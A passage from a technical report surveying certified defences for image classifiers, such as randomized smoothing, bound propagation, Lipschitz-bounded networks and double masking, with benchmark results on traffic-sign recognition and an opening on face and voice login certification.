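This argument doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to any model of any size. The certified radius is also the largest that can be proved from p alone, because for any larger change, some base model with the same p would make g's answer flip. Real networks usually withstand larger changes than the certificate guarantees. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples for 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% within twice the radius.

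Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on an estimate:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p, by a method that gives too high a bound at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

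The second batch has to be fresh because the most common class in the first batch may have come out on top partly by chance. To reach a lower bound of 0.99, the classifier must assign that class to about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies.

Even if all n copies agree, the radius R is finite. With a permitted failure level of α, the lower bound on p is then α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. In practice, a larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes images harder for f to recognise. Developers therefore train f on noisy images, but the noise still lowers accuracy, which is why clean accuracy was lower at the larger radius in the ImageNet results given earlier.

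Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Getting an answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of unaltered images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also exploit this mode, because a change slightly smaller than R may bring the vote so close to even that the system abstains, although the true majority has not changed.

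Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, object that a failure rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. The second point is weaker than the first, because when 100,000 copies all agree, cutting the failure rate α from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. The computation needed for sampling is a serious obstacle at any failure rate, especially in a moving car.

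Smoothing is also a poor fit for the ℓ∞ norm, where *GSmooth* (2022) describes a "curse of dimensionality". On a 224 by 224 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers a uniform shift of only about 0.4 of a step on the 255-step pixel scale. Cohen and colleagues partly address this by noting that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so developers can raise σ along with the resolution.

### Smoothing over rotation, brightness and blur

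Tilting a sign by ten degrees changes most of its pixels, and the ℓ2 norm of that change far exceeds the radii above. Changes in lighting cause the same difficulty. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. But an attacker who can only rotate an image chooses just one number, the angle, so it is natural to add the noise to the angle.

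Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) proved in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that the same formula holds for rotations, measured in degrees. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by many random angles drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and returns the most frequent answer. If the attacker has rotated the image by γ, each total angle is γ plus a random angle, so the attack only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to γ. The earlier proof therefore applies with angles in place of images. With σ = 10° and p at least 0.99, the certificate covers every rotation of up to about 23° in either direction.

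This depends on two transformations combining exactly into one. Li and colleagues show that this holds for blur, for adding a constant to every pixel, and for a sideways shift if the software fills the gap at the edge by reflection. They derive a separate formula for changing brightness and contrast together. The amount of blur can only be positive, and they find that noise drawn from an exponential distribution, which is never negative, gives a larger certified range for blur than noise drawn from a bell curve.

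Pixels sit on a square grid, so software that rotates an image has to estimate the new pixel values by blending neighbouring pixels, a step called interpolation. Rotating a picture by 15° twice therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30° once. The differences are small, but an adversarial change can be small too, so a proof has to account for them.

Fischer and colleagues repair the argument with a second layer of smoothing. They compute an upper limit E on the ℓ2 size of the interpolation error, then add pixel noise so that the inner classifier gives the same answer despite any error up to E. The outer layer smooths over angles as before. Each random angle now needs its own batch of noisy copies, so the total number of runs is the number of angles times the number of copies per angle. In most versions of the method, E is a statistical estimate.

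Interpolation also complicates the check on images in use. The check relies on distance being symmetric, but rotating a received picture back does not restore the original exactly. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute ranges that contain every original the received picture could have come from, and bound the error over all of them. Earlier certificates for rotation covered only test images.

Li and colleagues instead rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles, certify an ℓ2 radius at each one using pixel noise, and show that rotating the image between neighboring angles never changes it by more than that radius. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against all rotations within 30°.

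*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) also removes the problem, by defining the attack differently. It adds the attacker's angle to the random angle and then rotates the original image once, so there is no second interpolation. The paper certified 39% of ImageNet images for rotations within 10°, using 100,000 samples per certificate. However, its proof describes a system that can still rotate the original, whereas a real system receives a picture that somebody has already altered. This difference and the different angles make the two groups' percentages hard to compare.

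### Bound propagation and complete verification

Smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. Bound propagation instead follows the possible inputs through it layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive y means "stop". For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 0.8, so the answer is "stop".

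If each input can change by up to 0.1 (an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1), x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and their difference between 0 and 0.4, and ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged. So y is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive, and no permitted change can alter the answer. The proof takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower ends of the ranges and once for the upper ends.

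At a radius of 0.25 the answer still cannot flip, but the same method fails to prove it. The sum now lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the difference between −0.3 and 0.7, which ReLU turns into 0 to 0.7. The lower bound on y becomes 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the method cannot rule out a flip. This bound is too low because the intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x₁. It combines the lowest value of h₁, which requires the smallest possible x₁, with the highest value of h₂, which requires the largest.

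A more careful calculation splits the problem according to whether the second neuron is active:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5.

Since y is positive in both cases, the answer stays the same throughout. Plain intervals can certify this input only for radii below 0.2, while the true limit is 0.4. In a deep network this overestimation builds up from layer to layer, and if the network wasn't trained for certification, the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Training for narrow ranges helps but can constrain the network too much. Cohen and colleagues cite one well-known method of certified training that constrained networks so heavily that many of their weights became zero.

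The calculation above improved on plain intervals in two ways. It kept y as an expression in the inputs instead of reducing each neuron to a pair of numbers, and it split the problem into cases in which each ReLU became a straight-line function. Verification is called complete if the software keeps splitting until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. Interval propagation is incomplete, because a failed proof may mean only that the ranges were too wide.

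The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Fifty neurons that could be either active or inactive give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a thousand trillion. Good software rules out most cases early, but no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. Mangal and colleagues credit Katz and others with the 2017 proof that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check by running the network, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

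Verification is hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. One such puzzle is a list of m conditions such as "A or B or not C", in which each letter is either true or false. Deciding whether some choice satisfies all of them is a standard NP-complete problem. A network can encode the puzzle by representing each letter as an input between 0 and 1, and "not C" as 1 − C. Each condition's score is the sum of its three terms, capped at 1. The network adds these scores and subtracts a penalty for each input x equal to the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A few ReLU neurons can compute each score and penalty. The total reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition is true. If the network is built to change its answer when the total reaches m, checking whether any input in this range changes the answer solves the original puzzle. A verifier that was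 always fast would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

In practice, the difficulty of a proof depends on the network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, used α,β-CROWN, the program that won the main verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, then splits the problem into cases. They allowed five minutes per image because the competition's results showed little gain after that. To keep the proofs manageable, they chose four-layer networks that take greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels.

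They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying only the random seed that starts the training. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of inputs the verifier certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Each certificate still holds for the network it describes, so a manufacturer that verifies the exact network it ships can rely on the result. But this variation makes a comparison of two training methods much weaker evidence when it uses only one network for each.

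### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a network that gives every class a score, and with distances in the ℓ2 norm, this means

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The radius follows from the margin M, the gap between the top score and the runner-up. To change the answer, an attacker must raise some other class's score and lower the top score by amounts that add up to at least M. The cheapest way to do this is to split the work evenly, moving each score by M/2, which moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of M/√2. The input must therefore move by at least that distance divided by L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state the resulting radius:

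R = M / (√2 L).

If "stop" scores 2.1, the runner-up scores 1.3 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.8/1.41, or about 0.57.

When a single score decides between two answers, the factor √2 disappears and R is the distance from the score to the threshold, divided by L. This form applies to logins. If an impostor's photograph scores 0.2 against a threshold of 0.6, no change smaller than 0.4/L can get it accepted, provided that L covers the entire calculation from pixels to similarity score.

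Finding the exact L of a deep network is impractical, but an upper limit is easy to compute, because the Lipschitz constant of two layers in sequence is at most the product of their separate constants. In the two-neuron network above, the first layer multiplies distances between inputs by exactly √2, ReLU never increases them, and the final subtraction multiplies them by at most √2, so L is at most 2. With a score of 0.8, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.8/2 = 0.4. The nearest input at which "stop" loses its lead is (0.6, 0), exactly 0.4 away, so no larger radius could be certified here.

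The bound is much looser for ordinary deep networks. If each of 32 layers stretches its input by at most 1.1, multiplying these limits gives 21. The whole network usually stretches its input by less than that, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that, on a normally trained network, multiplying the layers' limits made L about 40 times too large, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

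The remedy is to build the network from parts that preserve distances. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, so the matrix's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and multiplying the constants of many such matrices doesn't loosen the bound. (The first layer of the two-neuron network is an orthogonal matrix times √2, which is why that bound was exact.) The need for tight bounds rules out some popular designs. Self-attention, the central component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that the usual shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give loose bounds. With simpler shortcuts, they produced the first certificates on ImageNet that did not depend on random sampling.

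LipNeXt, published in January 2026, applies the idea to networks with one to two billion parameters. Normal training would stop its matrices from being orthogonal, so Hu and colleagues make every update a small rotation and reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data. They combine information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of the features one position sideways, up or down. They prove that such shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only filters that preserve all distances among those that slide over a single channel of an image and wrap around at its edges.

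The larger network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The 2023 design's certified accuracy was 35.0% at the smaller radius and 14.2% at the larger. Size accounts for part of the improvement. On a subset of 400 classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

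Smoothing still certifies more pictures at the larger radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of ImageNet pictures at radius 1, with 57% clean accuracy, using a network less than a fiftieth the size of LipNeXt. But LipNeXt is faster, because developers compute L once, after training, and each later decision needs only one run of the network and one division. Of the methods here, it seems the most practical for checking every frame in a car.

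Le and Cao say that some published improvements, including LipNeXt's gain of about 8 points at radius 1, are smaller than the variation they measured between random seeds. The criticism is partly fair, since the LipNeXt results come without confidence intervals. But Le and Cao measured that variation on small networks with ordinary training, and networks built to have tight bounds may vary much less. Training several copies of LipNeXt with different seeds would show whether its gain exceeds the variation, but would take a lot of compute for a network this large.

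### Double masking against adversarial patches

ℓ2 certificates are of little help against a sticker, which may change a few pixels completely. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removes the sticker's influence by covering it. The defender doesn't know where the sticker is, so the method covers different parts of the image in turn. It works with any classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels and still describes *PatchCleanser* as the state of the art for images with one label.

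The first step is to choose a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. Each mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the distance between the starts of neighbouring masks, minus one pixel. Saxena and Verma use images of 32 by 32 pixels, a 5 by 5 patch and 9 by 9 masks. The masks lie on a grid of six rows and six columns, and neighbouring masks start at most 5 pixels apart. Along one edge, with pixels numbered from 0, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 8 and the second starts at pixel 5. A patch that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 8, so the first mask covers it, and the second mask covers a patch that starts at pixel 5.

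To classify an image, the system then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the base model on 36 copies, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all of these doubly masked copies give the same answer as the first mask did, return that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

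A simple majority vote would be unsafe because a strong patch may make the classifier mislabel every copy in which some of the patch remains visible, leaving only one copy with the correct label. But a single label that differs from the rest can also be wrong, for example if that copy's mask covers an important part of the picture or the patch fools the classifier on that copy alone. The second round of masks distinguishes these cases.

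The certificate comes from testing the base model on the clean image with each of the 36 single masks and each of the 630 pairs of different masks, 666 combinations in total. If the base model gives the correct answer on all 666, the full procedure returns that answer for every possible patch. This is because once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, so the base model's answer is one of the 666 already tested.

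Suppose, then, that the clean image has passed and somebody adds a patch. An incorrect answer would have to come out of one of the three steps:

- **Unanimous first round.** At least one mask covers the patch, and its copy gives the correct answer. If all the answers agree, they are all correct.
- **Minority answer that passes.** Whatever the first mask was, one of the second masks covers the patch, and that copy gives the correct answer. A minority answer can pass only if every second mask agrees with it, so it must be correct.
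- **Majority answer by default.** If the majority were wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch would be in the minority with the correct answer. All of its doubly masked copies would be correct too, so the second step would already have returned that answer.

Therefore, no incorrect answer can get through. The proof does not depend on what is printed on the patch, and it holds even if the attacker knows the base model and every mask.

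The method always returns an answer, whereas Xiang and colleagues note that an earlier defence could only detect a patch and abstain. A system can also run the 666 tests on a picture it has just received. If all the answers agree, the defended classifier would have given the same answer for the original picture. The same theorem applies with the roles reversed, because the original differs from the received picture only inside the patch.

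An ordinary image usually needs only the first 36 runs, while a full check needs 666. At 30 frames a second, fully checking one sign in every frame would take about 20,000 runs a second. A coarser grid of nine masks reduces the full check to 45 runs, but each mask must then be 14 by 14 pixels and covers 19% of the image instead of 8%. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant with the same guarantee in which the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, though it has lower clean accuracy.

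The guarantee assumes that the defender has not underestimated the size or number of patches. A sticker slightly larger than planned may escape every mask, and two stickers require a different set of masks. The base model must also recognise the object when two parts of the image are masked. This works well for photographs on ImageNet, where Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Road signs are harder because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit.

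### The methods compared

"Certain" in this table assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. The run counts use the settings described above.

| Method | Changes covered | Certain or probabilistic | Model runs per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Any change up to an ℓ2 radius | Probabilistic, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate | About 100 for an answer, 100,100 for a certificate |
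| Smoothing over transformations | A range of angles, shifts, blur or brightness | Probabilistic | About 100,100, and many times more where interpolation errors need a second layer of smoothing |
| Interval bound propagation | Any change up to an ℓ∞ radius | Certain, but often fails to find a proof | Equivalent to about 2 |
| Complete verification | Usually any change up to an ℓ∞ radius | Certain, and always reaches a verdict given enough time | No fixed number; Le and Cao stopped after five minutes |
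| Lipschitz-bounded network | Any change up to an ℓ2 radius | Certain | 1 |
| Double masking | Any content in one patch of limited size, anywhere in the image | Certain | 36 to 666 |

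## Benchmark results for certified traffic-sign classifiers

On stored photographs of German road signs, double masking has certified up to 60% of test images against a small patch. Against slight changes to every pixel, the leading verification programs certified no sign images in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 rounds of an annual competition, mostly because the networks in that task are in fact easy to fool. The two results concern different networks and attackers, so they don't show which method is better. In both cases, though, almost no images could be certified for networks with ordinary training.

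### The German sign photographs

Both results use GTSRB, whose photographs show 43 types of German traffic signs, including speed limits, warnings and stop signs. The photographs vary in angle, lighting and how faded the sign is. Each is cropped to a single sign, so GTSRB tests the classifier but not the detector.

A network trained on German signs may be less accurate on signs from other countries. Postovan and Eraşcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, describe a network trained on GTSRB that correctly labelled 96.5% of German test images but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, although the test included only kinds of sign that the countries share. Its certified accuracy on those Chinese images therefore cannot exceed 81.5%. A GTSRB figure probably overstates how accurate a network would be in a car sold in several countries.

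### Certified accuracy against a patch

Saxena and Verma tested double masking against one square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. This is equivalent to a sticker about 9 cm wide on a round sign 60 cm across that fills the image.

The benchmark covers two networks. The small one has 0.73 million parameters and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. The large one is ResNet-50, a standard design with 23.6 million parameters, which takes images of 128 by 128 pixels and was pretrained on ImageNet. Each network was trained separately on ordinary images and on masked images, and all four resulting versions were tested on the same 2,000 GTSRB images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with and without double masking.

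| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, double masking | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, double masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small, masked | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With ordinary training, the two networks certified only 34 and 96 of the 2,000 images, because they often misread signs when a mask hid the middle. The small network misread about 3% of images when one mask covered the edge of the picture, but 50% to 59% when the mask was one of the four central ones.

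The certificate magnifies such errors because it requires the right answer on all 666 mask combinations. Even a network that read 99.9% of masked copies correctly would certify only about half of all images if its errors were independent. Real errors cluster on particular images and masks, which raises that share, but a network that fails half the time under a central mask cannot certify most images.

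Saxena and Verma's remedy is to train the network on the pictures it will have to read. They cover each training image x with two masks from the defence's own set, mᵢ and mⱼ, and adjust the network f to minimise the average of

ℓ(f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y),

where y is the correct label, ℓ measures how wrong the answer is, and ⊙ means that the mask blacks out its part of the picture. They pick the second mask at random from all 36. Half the time they pick the first from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid, and otherwise from all 36. About 85% of training images therefore have at least one mask from the middle. Nothing else changes, so the proof still holds.

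The gain of 52 to 55 percentage points looks dramatic partly because it is measured against a weak baseline, a network with no occlusion training. Saxena and Verma note that the original developers of double masking already fine-tuned their networks on images with random patches blanked out, and that later researchers improved on this with another form of occlusion training. The comparison shows that training on occluded signs is essential, but not how much better the defence's own masks are than random ones.

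Double masking also makes the classifier worse at reading intact signs. Accuracy falls from 99.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with no defence to 93.7% for the protected system, so the car misreads about one intact sign in 16 instead of one in 125. Saxena and Verma emphasise that masked training lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 and 2.4 points, but they are comparing systems that already use double masking. A manufacturer would more likely compare the protected system with an undefended one. Since researchers' demonstrations are the main evidence of attacks on signs, many manufacturers would reasonably reject the defence for a car that only displays the speed limit.

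The last two columns of the table show results under a real attack. For each image, Saxena and Verma chose a random position and adjusted the patch in 100 steps to make the undefended network fail. Double masking made results slightly worse with ordinary training, because the network misread so many masked copies, but improved them with masked training, where ResNet-50 reached 85.7%.

That figure is probably too favourable, since the attack did not optimise the patch's position or account for the defence. Against the worst patch at the worst position, accuracy on these images is between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%. All the patches were digital, so the experiment did not test printed stickers seen through a camera.

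### Speed-limit signs

Speed limits are the most important signs for the driver-assistance systems that EU law requires, and the hardest to certify with masks. A 30 sign differs from an 80 sign by only one digit, whereas a stop sign has its own shape and colour. The test set included 651 speed-limit images, about a third of the total, and the small network certified none of them after ordinary training.

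Saxena and Verma do not report a separate figure for speed-limit signs after masked training, and it cannot be worked out from the overall certified accuracy of 60.0%. The best network certified about 1,200 images, and the other classes contain 1,349, so in principle it could have reached 60.0% without certifying a single speed-limit sign. This is unlikely, because masked training removed the concentration of errors under the central masks, and the network may have learned to use the parts of digits that stick out from behind a mask. But the certified accuracy for speed-limit signs could easily be far below 60%.

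If two masks together hide everything that distinguishes a 30 from an 80, the two masked pictures are identical, and no amount of training will enable a network to tell them apart. Smaller masks would leave more of the digits visible, but they require many more runs, and a mask can never be smaller than the patch.

A designer could instead certify only that the sign is some speed limit, then look up the number on the map. This weaker guarantee would be easier to prove, but the car would then depend on the map for the number the driver needs.

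### Small changes to every pixel

Since 2023, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has included a traffic-sign task designed by Postovan and Eraşcu. The organisers give each program a network, an image and a radius. The program can prove that no change to the image within the radius alters the network's answer, disprove this with an adversarial example, or run out of time.

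The sign networks are binarized: nearly all their weights, and many of the signals passed between layers, are either −1 or +1. The largest network takes up 226 kibibytes, compared with 6,932 for the same design without binarization, so it would suit cheap hardware in a car. The three networks take images 64, 48 and 30 pixels wide and have clean accuracies of 96.5%, 95.3% and 81.5%, respectively.

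Postovan and Eraşcu randomly chose three GTSRB test images for each network and set five ℓ∞ radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps on the 255-step pixel scale). This gave 45 cases, each with an eight-minute time limit.

The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), and the 2026 results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The table lists only programs that solved at least one case.

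| Round | Program | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 0 | 31 | 4 |
| 2023 | Marabou | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| 2023 | PyRAT | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It would be easy to read the column of zeros as a failure of the verification programs, but most of the blame lies with the networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left only two of the 45 cases unsolved. Nine cases had the smallest radius, so at least seven of these nine images had an adversarial example within a single step of the pixel scale, a change nobody could see. Some images may have been misread even before any change, but the networks' accuracies suggest that this would apply to fewer than one in nine. (The programs may also use fractional pixel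 values, and some of these adversarial examples might stop working once rounded to a picture that a camera could store.)

Binarized networks are also hard to verify with bound propagation. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU neuron would output a value between 0 and 0.1. A binarized neuron outputs −1 for a negative input and +1 for a positive one, so its output could be either, which is the widest possible range. After a few layers, the bounds barely constrain the network's output. The jump from −1 to +1 also helps explain why these networks are fragile, since a tiny change to the input can flip a neuron's output.

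The task draws its images at random, and the organisers tightened the rules for accepting adversarial examples in 2026, so the fall from 43 refuted cases to 36 doesn't show that the networks or the program changed. Interest in the task has grown. In 2025 it was in the extended track, for tasks that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include, and by 2026 it had moved to the regular track. Vibecheck, which came second overall in 2026, was new that year. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

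Better results should be possible for networks trained to be certified. Another task in the 2026 competition used such networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2 steps, one network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At 8 steps, a network of the same design had 57.2% and 35.5%. Similar figures seem plausible for signs, which have more classes than CIFAR-10 but vary less within each class. The competition's sign task cannot test this because Postovan and Eraşcu chose its networks for accuracy and small size.

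There are proofs about norm-bounded changes to signs, but the example given earlier covered only one photograph, so it provides little evidence about a whole test set. When Postovan and Eraşcu designed their task, they knew of only one earlier verification study that used GTSRB. That study covered parts of the dataset and used simple networks of 70 to 1,300 neurons, far smaller than a practical sign classifier.

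### Detectors and moving cameras

A car also has to find the sign, and proofs about detection are at an earlier stage. VNN-COMP includes a task based on the YOLO detector, simplified to make proofs feasible: a much smaller network replaces the main part of the detector, and the image is reduced to 52 by 52 pixels. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases and refuted none.

The property it proved requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence after any permitted change. This would rule out a hiding attack of that size, but the detector could also report objects that are not there and still pass, so appearing attacks would need a separate proof. The property also does not require the box to stay in the right place, which matters if a classifier then reads whatever is inside it. The task's description doesn't include the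 size of the permitted changes, so the 66 proofs are hard to compare with the figures above.

A second detection task uses a small YOLO network and takes its name from CCTSDB, a collection of Chinese road scenes with labelled signs. Four programs solved all 39 cases in 2026, proving 11 and refuting 28. The task was much easier than the GTSRB one because only two numbers can vary, instead of thousands of pixel values. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the task, so it is unclear what kind of attack the two numbers represent.

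In the competition's MetaRoom task, a network recognises indoor objects while the camera moves forwards or turns slightly. For each movement, the task's designers compute the lowest and highest value that every pixel can take, and the competing program must prove that the network's answer stays the same for all images within those ranges. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and refuted six. However, the camera typically moved forwards only a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second, or turned only 0.00025 degrees.

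These limits are small partly because the pixel ranges include many images that no camera movement could produce. A camera movement changes pixels together, but the ranges let each pixel vary independently. Smoothing over the movement itself avoids this problem and can cover much larger movements, such as the rotations described earlier.

### Reliability of the figures

Random variation in the choice of test images has little effect on the patch results. With 2,000 images, a certified accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 2 points. The competition's sign task uses only nine images per round, which can reveal a fragile network but are too few for estimating certified accuracy.

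Chance in training is harder to dismiss. In Le and Cao's digit-recognition experiment, described earlier, the share of certified inputs differed by 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten networks. When they repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of that share was 5 to 12 points, depending on the radius.

The digit result partly reflects the choice of radius. The average share of certified inputs fell from 82% at a radius of 0.006 to 54% at 0.007 and 22% at 0.008, so a network that withstands changes only 0.001 larger than another can have a certified accuracy about 30 points higher. Reporting results at several radii would show whether one network is much more robust than another or only slightly more.

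Saxena and Verma trained each network only once per setting. Their main result probably still holds, because masked training gave almost the same large gain in two very different networks, which is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds both times. The 6.5-point difference between the small network and ResNet-50 is less certain. Nobody seems to have measured how much double-masking results vary between seeds. They may vary less than Le and Cao's results, since they depend on ordinary accuracy on masked images, which tends to be stable.

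A manufacturer could train ten networks and ship the one with the highest certified accuracy, but that figure would be too high if the same images were used to choose the network and to report the result. Le and Cao split their 100 test inputs into two halves to see whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars frost, though some of that drop is probably noise, because each half had only 50 images and the differences between networks were small. A manufacturer can easily avoid the problem by choosing the network on one set of images and reporting its certified accuracy on another.

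The verification software can also be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 cases with an adversarial example hidden by the designers, so any reported proof of robustness had to be false. NeuralSAT reported 12 such proofs, and CORA, another verification program, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in all 50 cases, but its own developers had designed the test. Kaulen and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples worked on one type of hardware but not another because of rounding differences. A manufacturer should therefore check important proofs with a second program and test the network on the chip that will run it in the car.

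Time limits also affect the figures, but only by making them too low. For the CIFAR-10 networks mentioned above, the researcher who proposed the task allowed α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds per image. At a radius of 2 steps, certified accuracy was 60.3% for a wider version of the network and 66.0% for the standard version. But the program ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one. The wider network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, and score lower only because it is harder to verify.

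### Running cost

Complete verification can take minutes per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. Double masking is much closer to being practical. At 30 frames a second, the full check described earlier takes 19,980 runs of the network per second, but producing an answer without a certificate takes only 1,080 if the predictions for all the masked copies agree. If some predictions differ, the number of runs falls between these figures. For example, if the predictions for the four central masks differ from the rest, that frame may need up to 170 runs.

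Masked training should therefore also reduce the computation needed at run time. With ordinary training, the small network misread at least half the images under a central mask but only about 3% under an edge mask, so its predictions under different masks must have differed on roughly half of all intact signs. Such differences should be much rarer after masked training, though Saxena and Verma do not report how often they occurred. They computed all 666 answers for every image, so they tested 2,000 images instead of the full 12,630, which would have taken about 8.4 million runs per network.

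The choice of network matters as much as the number of runs. The small network has about a thirtieth of ResNet-50's parameters and takes images with a sixteenth as many pixels, but its certified accuracy is only 6.5 points lower. It looks like the better starting point for a car with limited computing power.

A car could also certify fewer frames. A sign that stays readable for two seconds appears in 60 frames, and certifying one of them takes 666 runs, compared with 39,960 for all 60. If the first attempt fails, the car can try a later frame, in which the sign is larger and sharper. But a closer view doesn't help much if the certificate failed because the masks hid the digits. The network scales every cropped sign to the same size, so the masks would cover the same part of the sign in the later frame.

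## Benchmark results for certified face and voice recognition

Researchers have certified much less for logins than for road signs. A proof published in 2024 covers face verification, but it guarantees very little unless the network is specially trained. A 2025 method certifies which of about a thousand enrolled speakers a recording belongs to, but only against changes so small that, if spread evenly across the recording, they would be smaller than the smallest step ordinary digital audio can store. Nobody seems to have published certified results for a face or voice login at the false match rates that products must meet.

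### Why logins are harder to certify

The German sign benchmark has 43 fixed classes, so a developer can measure certified accuracy for all of them before the car goes on sale. A face or voice network learns only to produce embeddings during training. Its users enrol later, and the network has usually never seen them. Researchers call this an open-set task. *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a network has no predetermined classes or class scores, which earlier certification methods for images rely on.

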